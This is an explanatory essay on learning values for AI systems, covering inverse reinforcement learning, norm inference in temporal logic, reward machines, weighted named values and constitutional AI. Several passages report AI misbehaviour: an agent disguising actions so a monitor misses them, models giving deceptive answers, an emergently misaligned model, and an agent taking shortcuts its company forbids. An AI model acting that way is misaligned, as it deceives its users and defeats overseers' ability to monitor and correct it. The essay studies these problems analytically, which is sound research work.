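Someone has to decide what a value requires in a new setting before judging whether it has transferred. Respect for a host may permit eating with the left hand in Seattle but forbid it in Delhi, so a model that gave the same verdict in both cities would be applying the value badly. This is harder to decide for honesty, which mostly means not saying false things in conversation but might also mean, for an agent, not disguising an action so that a monitor misses it. A developer who counts both as honesty will find more failures than one who counts only false statements.

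Studies must also decide how to count refusals. Suppose a model receives 100 questions, declines to answer 60 and gives deceptive answers to 20 of the other 40. Its rate of deception is 20% if refusals count as honest answers and 50% if they are excluded. Domingues and colleagues exclude refusals when they measure deception, because there is no answer to check, but count them as good conduct when the request is dangerous.

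Looking inside the network may help show whether a value has survived. In the replication with risky financial advice, the researchers took a direction associated with honesty from the original Llama model and added it to the activity of the misaligned one. This raised the misaligned model's honesty score from 46.2% to as much as 79.4%, well above the original model's, so it could still use something like the original concept of honesty. But it still gave misaligned answers between 20.8% and 24.2% of the time, down from 40.7%.

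Results also depend on who judges the answers. American crowdworkers set the standard for Delphi, GPT-4o scored the answers in the original work on emergent misalignment, and Anthropic measured Claude against expectations that the company had written itself. Asking more people doesn't necessarily settle which answer is better. In the second experiment by Kilov and colleagues, an average of 73% of assessors agreed on the better of two answers, but with eight or nine assessors per comparison, random choices would produce an average majority of about 64%. The assessors also rated professional philosophers no higher than lay people, which could mean that the philosophers had no special skill or that the assessors didn't recognise it.

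The people who eat in India are the obvious judges of table manners there. It is less clear who should judge an agent that works alone inside a company. Its user may be happy with a shortcut that the company forbids, and people outside the company may be harmed without ever learning what the agent did.

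## Would learning explicit rules or named values do better?

The 2017 critics wanted machines to have explicit norms that people could read and correct. They also objected that the rewards IRL usually infers depend only on the current step, while many obligations depend on something that happened earlier, such as a promise or a refusal.

### The robot in the corridor

Arnold and colleagues made this point with a three-state decision process written in logical symbols. The same process can be described as a hospital robot moving between a ward and a pharmacy through a corridor. The robot must go on to the pharmacy if it entered the corridor from the ward, and to the ward if it entered from the pharmacy, so the correct move from the corridor alternates.

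The robot cannot learn to alternate from any reward over these three states. Once it is in the corridor, its future rewards depend on where it goes next, not on where it came from, so turning towards the pharmacy is worth the same on every visit. If one turn is worth more, the best policy always takes it. If both are worth the same, alternating is one of the best policies, but so is every other pattern.

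Arnold and colleagues put the failure rate of any such policy at half, which is right if the policy is tested on the demonstrator's own trips, because half of those trips enter the corridor from each side. A robot acting on its own can do much worse. If it always turns towards the pharmacy, it gets the first trip right and then shuttles between the corridor and the pharmacy, turning the wrong way every time. In general, a robot that turns towards the pharmacy with probability x is wrong on x² + (1 − x)² of its visits in the long run. This error rate is lowest, at one half, when the robot is equally likely to turn either way.

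Other tasks have the same problem. *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021) proves that, for each of three ways of specifying a task, some tasks can't be expressed by a reward function of this kind. It also provides efficient algorithms that construct a suitable reward if one exists. *On the Limitations of Markovian Rewards* (2024) derives the exact conditions under which such a reward can express tasks that involve several objectives, attitudes to risk, or what is possible as well as what happens. Using these results requires a statement of the task, which a learner that is still trying to find out what people want doesn't have.

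### Care only with consent

Kasenberg, Arnold and Scheutz (2018), in *Norms, Rewards, and the Intentional Stance*, ran a test with a more realistic norm. A simulated robot looks after a sick person and should give care if and only if the person's last signal was consent. At each step, the person gives consent with probability 0.1, withdraws it with probability 0.1, and otherwise sends no signal. Each state records the current signal, if any, and whether the robot gave care at the previous step, so there are six states.

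In each of 500 trials, a standard IRL program learned a reward from 30 demonstrations, each 30 steps long, by a robot that followed the norm. Robots trained on these rewards gave unwanted care or withheld wanted care in 30% to 70% of time steps.

Kasenberg and colleagues blame the missing history, since the state doesn't include the person's current preference. But the state contains enough information to follow the norm. A robot could obey a signal whenever there is one and otherwise repeat its last action, which the state records. A reward based on both state and action can teach this by giving 1 point for the action the rule requires and 0 for the other.

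The program probably failed for the narrower reason that its features described only states. The next signal doesn't depend on what the robot does, so under a reward for states alone, the same action is best in all six. The robot therefore either always gives care or never does, and both policies are wrong about half the time, as in the trials. Fu and colleagues restricted rewards to states so that the rewards would transfer better, but here the same restriction makes consent impossible to learn.

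The general objection still holds in other cases. If the person had consented to a wash every morning, the robot's last action would usually be unrelated, and the state would not show whether the consent still stood.

### From behaviour to a formula

Kasenberg and colleagues prefer norm inference, which looks for a logical rule that would explain the behaviour. They use a method from Kasenberg and Scheutz (2017), in *Interpretable Apprenticeship Learning with Temporal Logic Specifications*. It has four parts:

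1. **A language.** Linear temporal logic builds rules from propositions, such as "consent given", and from operators for "always", "eventually", "at the next step" and "until". The consent norm becomes: always, if the person gives consent, care follows at each next step until the person withdraws consent, and if the person withdraws consent, no care follows until the person gives it again.
2. **A memory.** A program translates each candidate rule into an automaton, a device with a limited number of internal states that it changes as propositions become true. For the consent norm, the internal states have to distinguish "consent stands" from "consent withdrawn". Pairing the automaton with the original decision process adds exactly the history that the rule needs.
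3. **A violation cost.** This is the smallest number of time steps that one would have to delete from the record to make the rule true, with later steps discounted. If steps 3 and 5 break a rule and γ = 0.9, the cost is 0.9³ + 0.9⁵ = 1.32.
4. **A search.** The program generates random formulas, then repeatedly recombines and alters the better ones. It keeps a formula if no other is both shorter and a better fit. The fit is the violation cost of the demonstrations minus that of random behaviour, so a rule that everything satisfies earns no credit.

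Kasenberg and colleagues intend the violation cost to be higher for long violations than for short ones, but for consent violations it barely rises with their length. Suppose the person withdraws consent at step 3 and the robot gives care once more before stopping. Deleting step 4, which records the unwanted care, costs 0.9⁴ = 0.66. If the robot instead continues until the person consents again ten steps later, deleting step 3 is enough, because the record then contains no refusal, and the cost is only 0.9³ = 0.73.

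Kasenberg and Scheutz tested the search on two small problems. In one, the demonstrator always tried to reach a good state but succeeded only 1% of the time. When the program evaluated rules using only what happened, it found the right rule in 2 of 20 runs. In the other 18, it ranked a rule that nothing can satisfy above the right one. When it also used the actions the demonstrator chose, it found the right rule in all 20. This partly answers the complaint that a learner can't see intentions, because the demonstrator's attempts counted as evidence even when they failed.

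The other problem involved a vacuum-cleaning robot whose true rule was to keep vacuuming until the room was clean. The program never found this rule, but in every run it found simpler ones, such as "the room is always clean", which lead to the same behaviour in that room. Kasenberg and Scheutz think the simpler rules arguably describe the robot better. But in a house that also has a mop, a robot with the true rule would vacuum up spilt milk, while one with the simpler rule could use the mop. The demonstrations don't determine which rule to carry over to the new house, though a person can at least read the two formulas and see the difference.

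The main drawback of norm inference is that it is slow. The better version took about nine hours on the vacuum-cleaning problem, which has 77 states. Kasenberg and Scheutz acknowledge that IRL could easily handle both of their problems and would probably be faster. The number of possible formulas also grows exponentially with length. None of the formulas they report has more than 5 symbols, while the consent norm has 15. Kasenberg and colleagues expected norm inference to take a long time on the consent task and report no run of it, so the test that IRL failed doesn't show that norm inference would succeed.

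Kasenberg and colleagues did test norm inference on demonstrators with no norms. In 50 trials on a 4 × 4 grid, the demonstrator pursued randomly chosen rewards, and the program inferred rules from its movements. In many cases, an agent that followed these rules earned nearly as much reward as the demonstrator. They compare this to the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, in which we predict something's behaviour by treating it as if it had beliefs and desires.

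### Adding the past to the state

Defenders of IRL can point out that an ordinary reward can express the norm if designers add "consent stands" to the state, which doubles the number of states from six to twelve. Kasenberg and colleagues answer that designers won't know in advance which facts about the past matter, and that knowing this is "virtually equivalent to knowing the norm". Recording the whole history doesn't help either, because the robot would never be in the same state twice and so could never apply what it had learned.

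This answer is too strong. A hospital can record consents, promises and warnings without knowing exactly what each one requires, and leave the learner to work that out. But its list will omit whatever nobody thought of. Norm inference has the same weakness because it can build rules only from the propositions it is given, as Kasenberg and colleagues accept.

They also accept that a program could learn a reward and the necessary memory together. Later researchers have done this with reward machines, which *Reward Machine Inference for Robotic Manipulation* (2024) defines as a finite set of internal states, rules for moving between them, and a reward for each move. The same action can therefore earn different rewards depending on what happened before it. A reward machine for consent could give 1 point for care while the person consents and −1 after they withdraw consent.

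In *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning for Non-Markovian Rewards*, Topper, Velasquez and Atia (2024) inferred reward machines from behaviour alone. Their program starts with a random machine, changes some of its moves and rewards, and tends to keep changes that make the demonstrations more probable under the Boltzmann formula. It also favours simple machines. In one of their three grid tasks, an agent that gets wet has to dry off before it recharges. In another, delivering weak coffee earns 1 point and strong coffee earns 2. A noisy demonstrator averaged 1.37 points, and an agent trained on the inferred machine averaged 2.

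However, Topper and colleagues gave the program the labels for places, the possible reward values and the number of internal states. *Learning Reward Machines from Partially Observed Policies* (2025) also learns without seeing rewards or internal states. Shehab, Aspeel and Ozay (2026), in *Active Reward Machine Inference From Raw State Trajectories*, learn the labels as well. If a demonstrator acts differently in the same place after different histories, those histories must have led to different internal states. Their program collects all such pairs of histories and uses a logic solver to find labels and moves between internal states that fit them.

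Shehab and colleagues proved that histories longer than |S| × u² steps rule out no further possibilities, where |S| is the number of states and u is the largest number of internal states allowed. For the consent task with two internal states, this limit is 6 × 2² = 24 steps. But there are 6²⁴, or about 5 × 10¹⁸, possible histories of that length, and the proof assumes that the learner knows how the demonstrator would act after each one, so they also developed a way to choose which histories to ask about.

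The learned labels are also just numbers. An auditor might read that event 3 must come before event 7, and then have to work out that event 3 stands for consent. The designer no longer has to supply the vocabulary, but the result loses much of the readability that made explicit rules attractive.

### Bad conduct makes bad rules

In the invented town described earlier, managers chose the northerner in 700 of 1,000 ties. Suppose a norm-inference program has the proposition "northerner hired". Ignoring discounting, it would have to delete 300 decisions to make the record fit the rule "always hire the northerner", compared with about 500 if the managers had chosen at random. The rule fits better than chance, so the program could adopt it and favour the northerner in every tie, whereas the managers did so in 70% of them.

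Defenders can reply that anyone would notice this rule and strike it out, which is much harder with a prejudice inside a neural network. That is an advantage, but it depends on the vocabulary. If the designer leaves out "northerner" but includes "attended the old grammar school", and most of that school's pupils were northerners, the program may produce a rule about schools that looks harmless.

Some methods also assume that people's conduct reflects shared norms. In *Learning and Sustaining Shared Normative Systems via Bayesian Rule Induction* (2024), agents watch one another and update their belief in each candidate norm separately. This takes far less calculation than evaluating every combination of norms, since 30 candidates have about a billion combinations. Suppose an agent gives a norm a 10% chance of being in force, then sees five actions that are each three times as likely if it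 is. The odds rise from 1:9 to 243:9, a probability of about 96%. Agents would learn a harmful norm, such as shunning southerners, in the same way as a harmless one, such as queuing.

People can also write the rule first and use it to judge the demonstrations. Puranic, Deshmukh and Nikolaidis (2023) did this for simulated robot arms in *Signal Temporal Logic-Guided Apprenticeship Learning*, using logical descriptions of each task's goals and their order. They report that their method needed far fewer demonstrations than earlier ones. For ethics, the written rule would supply the moral premise that observation can't, and somebody would have to defend that premise.

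### Values with names and weights

Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues keep rewards but attach them to named values. In their introductory example, a driver cares about efficiency and sustainability. A route through the city scores −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while the motorway scores −2.1 and −1.2. If efficiency has weight 2 and sustainability weight 1, the city route is worth −5.6 and the motorway −5.4, so the driver takes the motorway despite caring more about efficiency.

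In the method's first stage, experts compare two sequences of actions and rate how much better one is than the other on a single value, such as sustainability. A neural network learns a reward for each value from these ratings. The second stage uses maximum-entropy IRL to infer, from a particular agent's observed behaviour, how much weight the agent gives each value.

The team tested the method on simulated firefighters who balanced professionalism (good and safe practice) against "proximity" (saving as many people as possible, even at great risk). The method recovered six sets of weights to within 0.002. It did less well on a map of 714 road segments in Shanghai, where agents weighed sustainability, comfort and efficiency.

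| True weights (sustainability, comfort, efficiency) | Inferred weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95% |
| 0, 0.67, 0.33 | 0.13, 0.70, 0.18 | 98% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 98% |

Inferred weights on named values are easy to read, but they can be wrong. The agent in the top row gives no weight to sustainability, but an auditor reading the inferred weights would conclude that it does. Roads that save time also tend to save fuel, so different weights can explain the same choices. The inferred weights led to the same routes as the true ones, apart from ties, so the auditor couldn't have found the mistake by watching the agent drive.

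The conditions were also easy. All the agents were simulated, the ratings came from their true rewards, and the program had each agent's complete policy, whereas a real application would have only a sample of behaviour. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues say it is unclear how far the results would extend to real data.

Whoever lists the values sets the vocabulary, and the experts decide what each value means. The method only works as intended if everyone observed shares these meanings, although the team note that "fairness" can mean balanced give and take or an equal division of work. The method also rules out negative weights, so someone who enjoys cruelty could at worst appear indifferent to kindness. A motive that isn't on the list may be mistaken for one that is. For example, if a driver avoids a district because southerners live there, the program's output might show that he values comfort.

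Names like "efficiency" apply in many domains, but their weights are harder to transfer. Suppose the efficiency scores above are hours. If another system records time in minutes and keeps the weights of 2 and 1, the city route scores −218 and the motorway −253.2, which reverses the driver's choice. People may also change their priorities with the setting. The researchers give the example of a driver who generally prefers efficiency but switches to sustainability in densely populated areas. A single set of weights can't represent that change.

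### Written principles for language models

Developers of language models combine written rules with observed choices. In 2022, Anthropic described constitutional AI, in which a model criticises and revises its own answers using written principles. A model then compares pairs of answers and picks the one that fits a principle better. Developers train a reward model on these choices and on people's choices about which answers are more helpful.

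Constitutional training turns principles into scores, so a large enough reward can outweigh a principle. In the hybrid that Arnold and colleagues proposed, the agent instead pursues reward only among the actions that best satisfy its norms. In their grid of nine squares, a robot can walk to either of two goals, one of which is forbidden. The forbidden goal is easier to reach and may carry a larger reward, but the robot goes to the other one. If the prohibition were only a penalty of 50 points, the robot would still choose the forbidden goal if its reward were 100 points higher.

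The developer writes the principles in ordinary language, so anyone can read them, but reading them does not show what the model learned from them. The work on reconstructing constitutions found that language models often disagree about which answer a principle favours.

The developer doesn't infer the principles from raters' choices, so raters' bad conduct doesn't automatically become a bad principle. It can still affect the result through the training data they provide. The model also interprets the principles using concepts from its pretraining text. If that text often presents southerners' complaints as unreasonable, a model told to be fair may dismiss them too, and nobody would find the fault by reading the principles.

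Written principles have their clearest advantage in new domains. A robot with the proposition "consent given" needs an engineer to specify which signal counts as consent in each new hospital. A language model can apply the word "consent" to a nod, a signed form or a message from a relative without further programming, although it may apply the word wrongly, since a relative's message may not be valid consent. In the experiments at Anthropic described earlier, advice revised to fit the company's constitution also improved conduct in scenarios where the model acted on its own.
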